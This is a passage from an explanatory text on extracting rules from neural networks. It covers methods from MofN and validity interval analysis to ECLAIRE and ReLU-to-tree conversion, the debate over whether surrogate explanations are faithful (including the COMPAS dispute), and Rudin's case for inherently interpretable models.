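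With many inputs there are too many combinations to check, so programs have to cut the search short. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, worked on two problems from molecular biology. For one of them, even the tightest safe limit on the length of a rule could have meant checking more than 100,000 sets of conditions. They limited the number of rules instead, and subset search returned about 300 for each problem. Many of these were variations on a single m-of-n rule, so Towell and Shavlik wrote an algorithm, MofN, that looks for such rules directly:

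1. Group the weights of each unit that lie close together.
2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average.
3. Drop the groups that don't affect whether the unit switches on.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, since the earlier steps may have changed when units switch on.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weights and a threshold.
6. Simplify the rule, if possible by removing the weights.

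For the bank's unit, 2.1 and 1.9 fall into one group with an average of 2.0. If the threshold stays at 1, the unit now switches on when 2 × (heavy debts + late payments) − 2 × guarantor is above 1. That happens exactly when at least two of these hold: heavy debts, late payments, no guarantor. This one rule replaces three, and the search is shorter because the program only has to check how many inputs in a group are on, not which ones.

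Towell and Shavlik report that their extracted rules came close to the accuracy of the networks on both problems. But these networks were unusual because Towell and Shavlik had translated experts' rules into the initial weights. Each unit therefore started with a meaning, and they assumed that training preserved it. In an ordinary network, an extracted rule may end in "then unit 17 is on", which would mean nothing to a loan officer.

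Both algorithms also treat every unit as fully on or fully off. If a unit outputs 0.4 and the next layer multiplies this by 5, rounding the output to 0 removes 2 from a sum that may decide the answer. Simplified rules cause a similar error by leaving out weak inputs, since twenty weights of 0.1 can add up to as much as one strong weight. Towell and Shavlik attribute most disagreements between the rules and the network to such small weights, and add that only copying the unit would limit the kinds of disagreement that occur.

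### Proving that a rule holds

Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, avoids both assumptions by checking rules against the network as a whole. The rules have the form "if every input lies within its given range, the class is C". To check one, validity interval analysis assumes that there is an exception and looks for a contradiction:

1. Restrict the inputs to the ranges in the rule.
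2. Restrict the output to values that would mean a different class.
3. Going forwards, calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit can take, given the ranges in the layer before it.
4. Going backwards, remove the values that don't fit the ranges in the layer after it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. If a range becomes empty, there is no exception, and the rule holds for every input it covers.

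The guarantor input to the bank's unit could also be any number from 0 to 1, to represent guarantees that cover part of a loan. If an applicant has heavy debts and late payments, the unit's sum then lies between 2.0 and 4.0. An exception would need a sum of 1 or less, so the rule holds for every partial guarantee, including amounts that no past borrower had. TREPAN's confidence test can't establish this, because its result depends on which applicants TREPAN happens to generate.

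A rule may be true even if the analysis fails to confirm it. The analysis works through one layer of weights at a time and passes on only a separate range of values for each unit, so it may allow combinations of values that the network never produces.

Thrun tested it on a small network with five hidden units that calculates the position of a robot arm from its joint angles. The rules had to separate safe positions from ones where the arm would hit the table. The program started from a random position, widened the range of each angle step by step, and kept each wider range for which it could still prove the rule. From one position it found that the arm is safe if the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°. This rule alone covers 17.1% of all positions.

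Most rules covered much less. In Thrun's table, the first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the positions, the first 100 covered 47.8%, the first 1,000 covered 61.6% and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. (The text says 11 rules covered more than half, which doesn't fit the table.) Near the tabletop, the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, and no finite number of box-shaped rules can fill a curved region completely. So the rules were provably correct, but there were far too many to read. Thrun remarked that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that anyone would find a way to turn arbitrary networks into accurate and compact rules.

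### Substituting backwards through the layers

These methods were slow to reach networks with many layers. Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed 14 algorithms and found only one intended for deep networks, DeepRED, by Zilke and colleagues. It extends an earlier method for a single hidden layer, CRED, and uses decision trees to describe each layer in terms of the one before:

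1. Run the training records through the network and store the value of every hidden unit.
2. Train a tree to predict the network's answer from the last hidden layer. One of its branches might be "if h1 > 0.6, h2 ≤ 0.2 and h3 > 0.5, predict default".
3. For each condition, such as h1 > 0.6, train another tree to predict from the preceding layer whether the condition holds.
4. Put the rules from these trees in place of the conditions.
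5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until all the conditions are about input features.

The number of rules explodes in step 4. Suppose the preceding layer can satisfy each of the three conditions in ten different ways, so each condition has ten rules. The original rule fires when all three conditions hold, and any of the ten ways for h1 can go with any of the ten for h2 and any of the ten for h3:

10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules

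If each of the ten rules has two conditions, the combined rules have six each. One more layer, again with ten rules per condition, turns each of the 1,000 combined rules into a million, for a billion in total. A program can delete combinations that contradict themselves or repeat others, but it may run out of time or memory first.

Multiplication also magnifies small differences between trees. If a slightly different sample of borrowers produces 12 rules per condition instead of 10, the first substitution gives 1,728 rules instead of 1,000. Errors build up too. If each of the three trees is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time.

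REM-D, by Shams and colleagues, improves on DeepRED by using a better tree learner and saving memory by substituting rules as soon as it extracts them. Its running time is still exponential because, like DeepRED, it replaces conditions one by one.

### Replacing whole premises

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the multiplication by replacing the whole "if" part of a rule, its premise, at once. Their algorithm, ECLAIRE, handles every hidden layer separately:

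1. Learn rules that predict the network's answer from the values in that layer.
2. For each rule, mark the training records that satisfy its premise.
3. Learn rules that predict these marks directly from the input features, and give them the class of the original rule.
4. Pool the rules from all layers. For a new case, the rules that fire vote on the class.

The premise "h1 > 0.6, h2 ≤ 0.2 and h3 > 0.5" is now one yes-or-no question. If the learner needs ten rules to answer it, the total is ten rather than 1,000, and a second premise that needs 15 rules brings the total to 25. With a standard tree learner, the running time grows at worst in proportion to d × N³ × m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training records and m the largest number of units in a layer.

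The tradeoff is that ECLAIRE links each hidden layer directly to the inputs, so its rules don't show how one layer builds on another. ECLAIRE also combines its rules by voting, so a single rule may not explain a prediction, as with Boomer's overlapping rules.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with REM-D, a version of DeepRED that uses the newer tree learner, and a query-only learner that fits rules to the network's predictions on the training records. The last is weaker than TREPAN because it doesn't generate new inputs. The table gives the fidelity of each rule set, with the average number of rules in brackets.

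| Task | Query-only | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XOR with irrelevant features | 53% (1) | 88.1% (9,150) | 88.2% (3,337) | 91.4% (87) |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 93.0% (22) | 92.3% (4,141) | 92.3% (1,573) | 94.7% (48) |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3% (13) | 89.3% (599) | 89.4% (71) | 89.4% (30) |
| Gamma rays | 85.4% (58) | 81.0% (5,143) | 81.1% (3,617) | 87.4% (396) |
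| Neutrinos | 94.1% (151) | 86.4% (263) | 87.3% (1,183) | 94.6% (1,485) |
| 26 letters | 60.3% (468) | 4.1% (16,203) | 4.0% (13,144) | 55.7% (1,219) |

In the XOR task, each of 1,000 cases has ten random features between 0 and 1. The class is 1 if exactly one of the first two features is above 0.5, and the other eight are noise. Four rules describe this perfectly, one for each combination of high and low. But testing either feature alone leaves the classes evenly split, so a learner that adds one test at a time has no good first test to choose. The query-only learner predicted the same class for every case.

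A hidden unit can make the problem easier for a decision tree. If the unit switches on only when the first feature is high and the second is low, the tree can learn to predict this one test at a time, because each test improves its prediction. This is probably why the three decompositional methods did so well here. ECLAIRE's rules seldom mentioned the eight irrelevant features, while many of DeepRED's and REM-D's did. But ECLAIRE produced 87 rules, although four would have been enough. The number of rules varied far more between runs for DeepRED, with a standard deviation of about 16,000, compared with 16 for ECLAIRE.

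Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose the XOR task because they expected the query-only learner to fail on it. Using the hidden layers helped much less on the breast cancer and physics tasks, where ECLAIRE's fidelity was between 0.1 and 2 percentage points higher than the query-only learner's and it used two to ten times as many rules. The tumour task provides little evidence about any of the methods, because always predicting the more common type would be right 91.3% of the time, more often than any of the rule sets.

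Results were worse on the letter task. The network classifies 95% of the letters correctly from 16 measurements of each image, but ECLAIRE's 1,219 rules reproduced only 55.7% of the network's predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that with 26 classes, too few records satisfy any one premise for the tree learner to recognize the pattern. DeepRED and REM-D performed close to random guessing, partly because they could finish within the six-hour limit only with settings that removed most of the detail from their trees.

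Much of the problem came from the tree learner, C5.0. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced it with CART, another standard tree learner, ECLAIRE's fidelity rose to 85.3% with 3,706 rules. The query-only method, also using CART, reached 85.2% with 1,094 rules, so the hidden layers added almost nothing to fidelity. ECLAIRE reached 88.8% when it could also learn rules directly from the inputs, but this took about 4,800 rules.

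The 3,706 rules average 12.3 conditions each, or about 46,000 in total, while the network has only about 12,000 weights. The rules are supposed to be the readable version, but they are much longer than a list of the network's weights and still misclassify about one letter in seven. These figures are also favourable, since Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried several settings for each method and reported the one that did best on the test data.

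### Turning a network into an equivalent tree

For one common type of network, there is a tree that makes no errors at all. Its hidden units are rectified linear units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is linear. For a network with two hidden layers, and with the constants folded into the weights:

output = W₂ A₂ W₁ A₁ W₀ x

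W₀, W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights. A₁ and A₂ contain a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off, so multiplying by them removes the units that are off. To build the tree, a program tests the units one after another. Each test checks whether a weighted sum of the original features is above zero, and each leaf contains the linear formula for its combination of on and off units.

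Suppose a small network for the bank has two hidden units. Write r for repayments as a percentage of income and l for the number of late payments:

h1 = max(0, r + 5l − 40)

h2 = max(0, r − 60)

The bank predicts default if h1 + h2 is above 10. The tree has four leaves.

| Is h1 on? | Is h2 on? | h1 + h2 | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | 0 | repay |
| no | yes | – | impossible, since r > 60 switches h1 on |
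| yes | no | r + 5l − 40 | default if r + 5l > 50 |
| yes | yes | 2r + 5l − 100 | default, since 2r is above 120 |

Everyone in the last row also has r + 5l above 50. The network is therefore equivalent to a single test of whether r + 5l is above 50, which is hard to see from its weights.

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, describes the construction for many kinds of network, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof for feedforward networks of rectified linear units. For smoothly curved units, the tree would need infinitely many branches, so Aytekin's title is too broad. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) use similar conversions for networks that choose actions.

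Converting a network into a decision tree can reveal exactly how it fails. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute y = x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. The converted tree had 16 leaves, and removing those that no input could reach left five. Below x = −1.16, the network's output is the straight line −3.67x − 3.22. This fits well enough inside the training range, but at x = −5 it gives about 15 instead of 25.

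Larger networks make the tree unmanageable. Its depth equals the number of hidden units, and each unit can double the number of leaves, so 64 units allow up to 2⁶⁴ leaves, or about 18 billion billion. Conversely, M units are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, as *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) describes. The network stores this tree compactly because all the leaves share the same weights, whereas a printed tree must list each one separately.

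The number of features limits how many of these leaves are possible. With two features, each of the 64 units in one layer divides the plane with a straight line, and 64 lines create at most 2,081 regions. With 64 or more features, all 2⁶⁴ combinations can occur.

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, RENTT, that limits the tree's size by building only the branches that training records reach. The tree then has at most as many leaves as there are records. In tests on small tabular datasets, RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for an earlier exact method. By extrapolation, the paper estimates that RENTT would convert a network of 10,000 units in 3 to 30 minutes, using 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory.

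The tree matches the network exactly on the records used to build it. If a new applicant activates a combination of units that no past borrower did, the program has to add a branch. Monke and colleagues concede that the trees are too complicated to read directly, because each test involves many features. They summarize a leaf by multiplying each weight in its formula by the applicant's value for that feature, and call the resulting scores "ground truth" feature importance.

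That label is too strong. The weights in a leaf are the slopes of the network's output there, so the scores are the same as gradient × input. As the "and" rule showed, these can add up to more than the output. Monke and colleagues make the total match the output by listing the constant in the leaf's formula separately. Their arithmetic is exact, but it doesn't establish which of several quantities should be called importance, and they acknowledge that the word has more than one meaning.

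The conversion also counts against the view that every decision tree is interpretable, since that view would make every network of rectified linear units interpretable too. The view could be restricted to trees that test one feature at a time, but such trees can only approximate a sloping boundary between continuous features, so the conversion would no longer be exact.

### Rules for attention in a language model

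The language models behind chatbots are transformers, networks that process text as a series of words or parts of words. At each word, an attention head collects information from earlier words, weighting each one by an attention score. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from these heads in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

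Single units in such a model are often hard to interpret, so Friedman and colleagues worked with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which rewrites the values in a layer as a sum of a few features chosen from a large collection. Each feature tends to respond to something more specific, such as the word "If". The extracted rules say which features before an attention head switch a given feature after it on or off. In simplified form, the feature's strength is

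max(0, Σ a_i × v_i)

where a_i is the share of attention that earlier word i receives and v_i is how strongly that word promotes the feature. The shares add up to 1 and depend on attention scores s_i:

a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

Suppose a feature promotes "English" as the next word after "speaks". If "Vancouver" is the only relevant earlier word and has v = 1, it gets all the attention and the strength is 1. This gives the skip-gram rule that a Canadian city followed at some distance by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.

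The word "Montreal", a city where most people speak French, has v = −0.5. If it is added and the attention scores are 2 for Vancouver and 3 for Montreal, the shares are 0.27 and 0.73. The sum is 0.27 × 1 − 0.73 × 0.5 = −0.10, so the feature stays off. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, because the feature switches on only if the distracting word is absent. They also found a few counting rules. For instance, one feature tends to be stronger when "games" appears several times.

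For each feature, they considered 10,000 pairs of an earlier feature and a current one, and ranked the pairs by influence. For most features, about 100 skip-gram rules were enough for a good description, though the fit was worse in later layers. Some features needed far fewer rules, such as one in the first layer that responds almost entirely to "If" followed later by "then".

In the first layer, absence rules applied to more than a quarter of the features. For example, one feature responds to the end of a web address but is weaker if "twitter" appears in the text. To confirm that such words suppress a feature, Friedman and colleagues inserted between one and four copies of the distracting word at the start of a text, and the feature became weaker with each copy. Looking at the weights reveals these rules. Researchers would easily miss them with the usual method of reading the texts that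 activate a feature most strongly, because the distracting word is generally missing from those texts.

The test of the rules was fairly easy. It checked only whether a feature was on or off, and compared the 100 texts that activated it most strongly with 100 that didn't activate it at all, so a rule that fails on borderline cases could still score well.

The rules also describe only the attention heads, one at a time, and leave out the layers between them, which transform the features further. In the first layer the conditions refer to words, but in later layers they refer to other features that someone has to interpret first. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each. At 100 rules per feature, that sample alone would take 1.44 million rules.

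## Whether extracted rules are faithful explanations

Rules extracted from a large network are usually either too long to read or wrong about some applicants. Rudin argues that this is unavoidable, because explanations of a black box "must be wrong". The argument goes like this:

1. If an explanation matched the model on every input, people could use the explanation and discard the model.
2. So if they still need the model, the explanation must be wrong for some inputs.
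3. They can't tell which inputs those are, so they can't trust the explanation of any particular decision, and therefore they can't trust the model either.

### How far the argument holds

A perfect copy could replace the model. The bank's two-unit network turned out to be equivalent to testing whether r + 5l is above 50, so the bank could have deleted the network and used the formula. Rudin adds that in such a case the original model was interpretable all along. That claim is less obvious, since nobody could see the formula in the weights until someone extracted it. Even after deleting the network, the bank would need the formula to explain the loans the network had already refused. A perfect copy can also be unreadable, like the trees with billions of leaves.

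*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) conjectures that a decision function with useful local explanations for all inputs must already be simple. This is similar to Rudin's claim but more careful. The theorems by Günther and colleagues also suggest it.

The claim that an explanation must be wrong somewhere applies only to surrogates that give an answer for every input. Thrun's rule for the robot arm, by contrast, covers only some positions and is provably right about all of them. It is incomplete and can't replace the network, because it gives no answer for the other positions. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines explanations in a way that allows for such partial coverage. It measures the error L(T, f, A) of a simple model T only on a chosen region A of the inputs to the black box f, along with T's complexity Ω(T). Among the models whose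 error on A is nearly as small as possible, the ones with low complexity count as explanations.

Rudin's conclusion about trust depends on people not knowing where the explanation fails. But the bank can run both the late-payment surrogate and the network on each applicant, so it would find that they disagree about applicant 4 before it sent her the wrong reason.

Error rates for parts of the surrogate, like those that State and colleagues estimate for single rules, help too. Suppose 80% of applicants reach leaves where a surrogate tree agrees with the network 99% of the time, and the other 20% reach leaves where it agrees only 54% of the time. The overall fidelity is the 90% that Rudin objects to:

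0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.90

If the bank prints the rate for each leaf, most applicants get an explanation that very likely matches the network, and the rest are warned that theirs may not. Doubts about an explanation need not extend to the network, because the bank can measure the network's accuracy on real outcomes without explaining its decisions.

These replies concern only outputs. Rudin also points out that even a surrogate with almost identical predictions might use completely different features. This objection is much harder to answer than the one about the 10%.

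### High fidelity from an empty rule

A surrogate can also have high fidelity without explaining the network's decisions. Suppose the bank's network predicts default for 5 of every 100 applicants. The rule "always predict repayment" then has a fidelity of 95%, higher than three of the four figures for TREPAN's trees. But it doesn't explain why the network refused those five applicants, who are the most likely to want an explanation.

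The rule "predict default if the applicant has two or more late payments" might identify four of the five applicants the network refused, but also flag five it accepted. It would then disagree with the network six times in 100, so its fidelity would be lower than the previous rule's.

| Rule | Fidelity | Refusals reproduced | F1 for "default" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always predict repayment | 95% | 0 of 5 | 0 |
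| Default if two or more late payments | 94% | 4 of 5 | 0.57 |

F1 combines the share of the network's refusals that the rule reproduces (4/5) with the share of the rule's refusals that are also the network's (4/9). Choosing between the rules by fidelity would mean picking the useless one.

An easy precaution is to report how much of the gap between the constant rule and a perfect score the surrogate closes:

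(fidelity − fidelity of the constant rule) / (1 − fidelity of the constant rule)

A surrogate with 96% fidelity to this network scores (0.96 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 0.2, which shows more clearly how little the surrogate has captured.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about a surrogate's features concerns COMPAS, the risk score behind the dataset of the same name. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. Northpointe sells it to American courts and keeps the calculation secret. In 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* accused the software of bias against Black defendants.

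ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the surrogate, a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether COMPAS rated someone medium or high instead of low. The features are race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. Being Black has a weight of 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher rating by 1.61. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with no priors, a felony charge and no later offence, the regression gives an 18% chance of a higher rating. For a Black man with the same age and record, it gives 26%. ProPublica reported this difference as a 45% increase.

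Rudin objects that ProPublica built a model that used race and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a surrogate model can use race as a proxy for them.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS score. Northpointe's guide gives a formula in which each year of age lowers the score by the same amount, but they found that the size of the drop changes with age. The lowest general score at each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors, fell by about 0.056 per year up to age 33, by 0.032 up to 50, and by 0.021 after that. They subtracted this age effect and trained four kinds of model to predict what remained. Adding race lowered a random forest's typical error only from 0.533 to 0.524, and that of boosted trees from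 0.520 to 0.506. They infer that, after accounting for age and criminal history, COMPAS depends at most weakly on race.

They are right that an accurate surrogate that uses race doesn't prove that COMPAS does. Their reconstruction is less secure, because they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and substance abuse that feed into the general score, and because including race slightly reduced the error of all four models. They also fault ProPublica for treating age as linear, but the published regression puts age into three bands. Bands cause a similar problem. By the reconstruction, an 18-year-old scores about 0.34 higher than a 24-year-old, but the regression treats them alike. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so some of that difference could end up in the weight for race.

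Northpointe later replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description for practitioners, and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this as a sign that age may indeed enter the model nonlinearly. They also acknowledged that they could find the flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because ProPublica had published its data and code.

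ProPublica never claimed that COMPAS takes race as an input, and *Machine Bias* reports that race is not among its 137 questions. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* explains that the regression was meant to find out whether race was related to high scores after controlling for other factors. Such a relationship could matter even if COMPAS doesn't use race, because its questions cover things like friends' drug use and parents' time in jail, which may be correlated with race.

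ProPublica also had evidence that didn't rely on a surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones as higher risk. Rudin and colleagues respond that these rates don't account for age and criminal history, but that objection concerns fairness rather than whether the surrogate was faithful.

The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), instead compared how well COMPAS scores predicted rearrest for white and Black defendants. They argue that higher average scores for one group aren't bias if that group is arrested more often. Police rearrested 73% of the white defendants with high ratings and 75% of the Black defendants with high ratings. When a rearrested defendant was paired with one of the same race who wasn't rearrested, the rearrested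 defendant had the higher score in about 69% of white pairs and 70% of Black pairs. They also found it odd that ProPublica used later arrests to predict scores that COMPAS had already given. Rudin suggests that criminologists had identified the problem with the surrogate's features, but the five criticisms that Flores and colleagues list don't include it.

Northpointe also argued that its scores were equally predictive for both groups. ProPublica replied with a comment by the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that a system could be unbiased from a judge's point of view and still be biased from a defendant's.

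Much of the dispute persists because the two sides want to know different things. ProPublica's regression describes how COMPAS scores vary with race among people whose records are similar on the variables it includes, but it doesn't show what COMPAS computes. Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, and under that name the regression would be easier to defend. One could also report several surrogates. Rudin and colleagues mention an analysis by Fisher and others that searched all models that approximate COMPAS well for those that depend on race the most and the least. If that dependence varied widely, readers would know not to assume that COMPAS uses the same features as any one surrogate.

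### Matching a network but missing its advantage

A bank that chooses a network because it predicts better than a simple model may want to know why it does. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows that a close surrogate can fail to reveal this. The study uses networks that predict numbers instead of classes, and measures how well the best linear surrogate g imitates the network f:

λ(f) = 1 − [average of (f(x) − g(x))²] / [variance of f(x)]

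This "linearity score" is 1 if a linear model reproduces the network exactly, and about 0 if it does no better than always predicting the network's average output. Eshbaugh compared each network with its surrogate and with a baseline, a linear model trained on the real outcomes. The last three columns are also R² scores, but measured against the real outcomes.

| Task | Linearity score | Baseline | Network | Surrogate |
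| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented curve, y = x sin(x) plus noise | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The curve tests whether the score works, since no straight line can follow it. On insurance costs, the surrogate captured 92% of the variation in the network's output, but it predicted costs less accurately than the network and even the baseline. The 8% it missed included whatever made the network better than a linear model.

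Eshbaugh explains why the surrogate is worse than the network, but not why it is worse than the baseline. If the network's errors were unrelated to the features, the best linear imitation of the network would also be the best linear fit to the data. So the surrogate probably copied a systematic error from the network, or the difference comes from fitting and testing on different records.

Eshbaugh trained the network on California house prices for the middle 80% of incomes. The linearity score was about 0.65 both in that group and among the highest 10% of incomes. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle group but 0.086 smaller in the high-income group, presumably because a straight line happened to extrapolate better. Among the lowest incomes, the linearity score fell to 0.289 and the network was again more accurate. A score of 0.65 is a loose match,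 but it stayed about the same between the middle and high-income groups even though the more accurate model changed.

The surrogates can still be good descriptions of what the networks predict. But the bank shouldn't use one to learn why its network outperforms a simple model unless the surrogate also outperforms that model. TREPAN's trees show that this is possible, because they kept part of their networks' advantage over trees grown directly from the data.

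### Testing the reasons by changing the inputs

The bank can test whether the network uses the features a rule mentions by changing those features. Suppose again that the network uses only whether repayments take at least 40% of income, and that the bank sets late payments to zero for applicants 5 to 8. The rule now predicts "repay" for all four, but the network still predicts default because their debts haven't changed. The rule's fidelity on these altered records is 0, which shows that its earlier agreement with the network was a coincidence.

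A bank can test even a vendor's secret model by changing an input and rerunning the score, as long as it can query the model. This test would not have settled the dispute about COMPAS, because race isn't an input. The open issue is how far the answers COMPAS does use act as proxies for race.

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) include tests of this kind for medical devices in *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration. They define fidelity as agreement with the mechanism behind a prediction, which most of the field calls faithfulness. Besides removing features, they recommend trying the explanation method on a model whose reasoning is already known, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with LIME, and randomizing a model's weights. Rules learned from a network's answers pass the randomization test too easily, because new weights give new answers and therefore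 new rules.

Lago and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is agreement with what a human expert would expect. If a classifier recognizes sick patients by text in the background of a scan, a heatmap that highlights the text is faithful, even though it looks wrong to a radiologist. The late-payment rule is unfaithful, but a loan officer would find it entirely sensible.

### Whether using hidden units makes rules faithful

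Decompositional extraction derives rules from the network's own units, not just from its answers, which is a reason to expect more faithful rules but doesn't guarantee them. ECLAIRE uses every hidden layer, yet on the letter task its original rules failed to reproduce nearly half of the network's answers. Its final rules also map inputs directly to classes, so they no longer include any testable claims about the units.

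Even a perfect match on every input may not settle what the units do. The bank's two-unit network predicts default if h1 + h2 is above 10. Because of how both units depend on debts, two other descriptions give exactly the same answer for every possible applicant:

- A: predict default if h1 is above 10.
- B: predict default if h1 is above 10 or h2 is above 10.

To tell them apart, a researcher can run the network on one applicant and replace a unit's value partway through, for instance with the value it had for another applicant. Researchers in causal abstraction, which compares networks with simpler accounts of their computation, call this an interchange intervention. For applicant 10, both units are normally 0 and the prediction is "repay".

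| Values forced on applicant 10 | Network | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h1 = 15, h2 = 0 | default | default | default |
| h1 = 0, h2 = 15 | default | repay | default |
| h1 = 6, h2 = 6 | default | repay | repay |

Descriptions A and B both have a fidelity of 1, but A passes one test and B passes two. No input could have revealed this difference. It is irrelevant to a refused applicant, because the last two rows force the network into states that no real applicant produces, but it matters to an engineer who wants to retrain or remove a unit.

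Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. They think a yes-or-no standard is unproductive because one can always find an explanation that differs from the model somewhere. They suggest measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or regions of the inputs. They also point out that many evaluations assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way. Descriptions A and B are a counterexample. On a graded view, B is more faithful than A, and both may be faithful enough for a letter to an applicant.

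### Approximation in science and in audits

Philosophers have defended approximate explanations by comparing them to scientific models. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies to Rudin that science has never demanded strict fidelity to the truth, and that scientists often deliberately distort things to make a theory usable. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* uses a similar idea against the "rationalization objection" that post-hoc methods produce excuses for a model's outputs instead of genuine explanations.

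Comparing a surrogate tree to the ideal gas law is fair, but it sets a high standard. Physicists can rely on the law, even though it treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, because they know roughly at which pressures and temperatures it fails. The bank seldom knows where a surrogate tree fails unless it measures the tree's fidelity at each leaf and tests the features. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accepts a similar condition. It defends post-hoc methods in research only if their users acknowledge that the explanations are approximate and put them through rigorous empirical tests.

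Audits often meet that condition, because the auditor can check a surrogate's findings in the model itself, as Bastani and colleagues did with their random forest for predicting diabetes. Rudin concedes something similar about a network that classified x-rays partly by the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine. Rudin writes that an interpretable model would have exposed this, and that "even an explainable model" would have done so.

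Critics still argue that any match between a post-hoc explanation and the model's reasoning is mere chance, a view that *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes and opposes. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) also reports the charge that these methods only rationalize decisions after the fact. "Chance" is too strong a word when a surrogate still agrees with the network after someone alters the relevant features, because that agreement rules out many other ways the network could be deciding. The critics described in the medical paper argue more convincingly that even an accurate account of the reasoning wouldn't justify accepting the output, since the reasoning itself may be bad.

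Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, admits that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree, but argues that post-hoc explanations have no formal relationship to the process that produced the decision, so someone who challenges one is only challenging an approximation. This is true of LIME weights and untested surrogate trees, but not of rules like Thrun's, which come with a proof. If a bank has proved that its network refuses everyone who meets certain conditions, an applicant who objects to that rule is objecting to the network itself, and the bank can't accept the objection without changing or overruling the network.

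## The case for building interpretable models from the start

Faithfulness is a problem only because the bank has two models, the network and the explanation of it. An inherently interpretable model avoids the problem, and Rudin wants courts, hospitals and lenders to use one whenever the stakes are high. Many don't try one because they expect an interpretable model to predict less accurately.

### Rudin's argument

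Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate on structured data with meaningful features, such as the bank's table of borrowers. Rudin writes that once such data is well prepared, neural networks, boosted trees and random forests often do no better than logistic regression or a rule list.

A readable model can also help a team prepare its data. From 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from old cable records and notes typed by dispatchers. Rudin (2025) recalls in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression, and that the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But the power engineers could discuss the regression with the team, and their comments exposed problems in the data. Reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.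 A team with a black box can also clean its data, but it gets fewer clues about what to clean.

Readable models also make it easier to account for facts that aren't in the database. Under the bank's linear model, applicant 8 scores 52, and the threshold is 40. If a loan officer learns that an illness caused her two late payments, he can see that they contribute 10 points and that she would still be over the threshold without them. A judge using COMPAS can't see how much each factor contributes. According to Rudin, the score ignores how serious the current charge is, and many judges may not know that they have to account for it themselves.

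Short models also reduce the chance of typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers. If clerks get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of questionnaires contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% for a model that needs three facts. Not every error changes the score. A defendant can also check three facts more easily than 130 answers.

The apartment-price experiments are a reason for caution, because seeing a model's weights made laypeople worse at correcting its bad predictions. The advantage of interpretable models seems most secure when people examine the model before anyone relies on it, as engineers did in Rudin's New York example.

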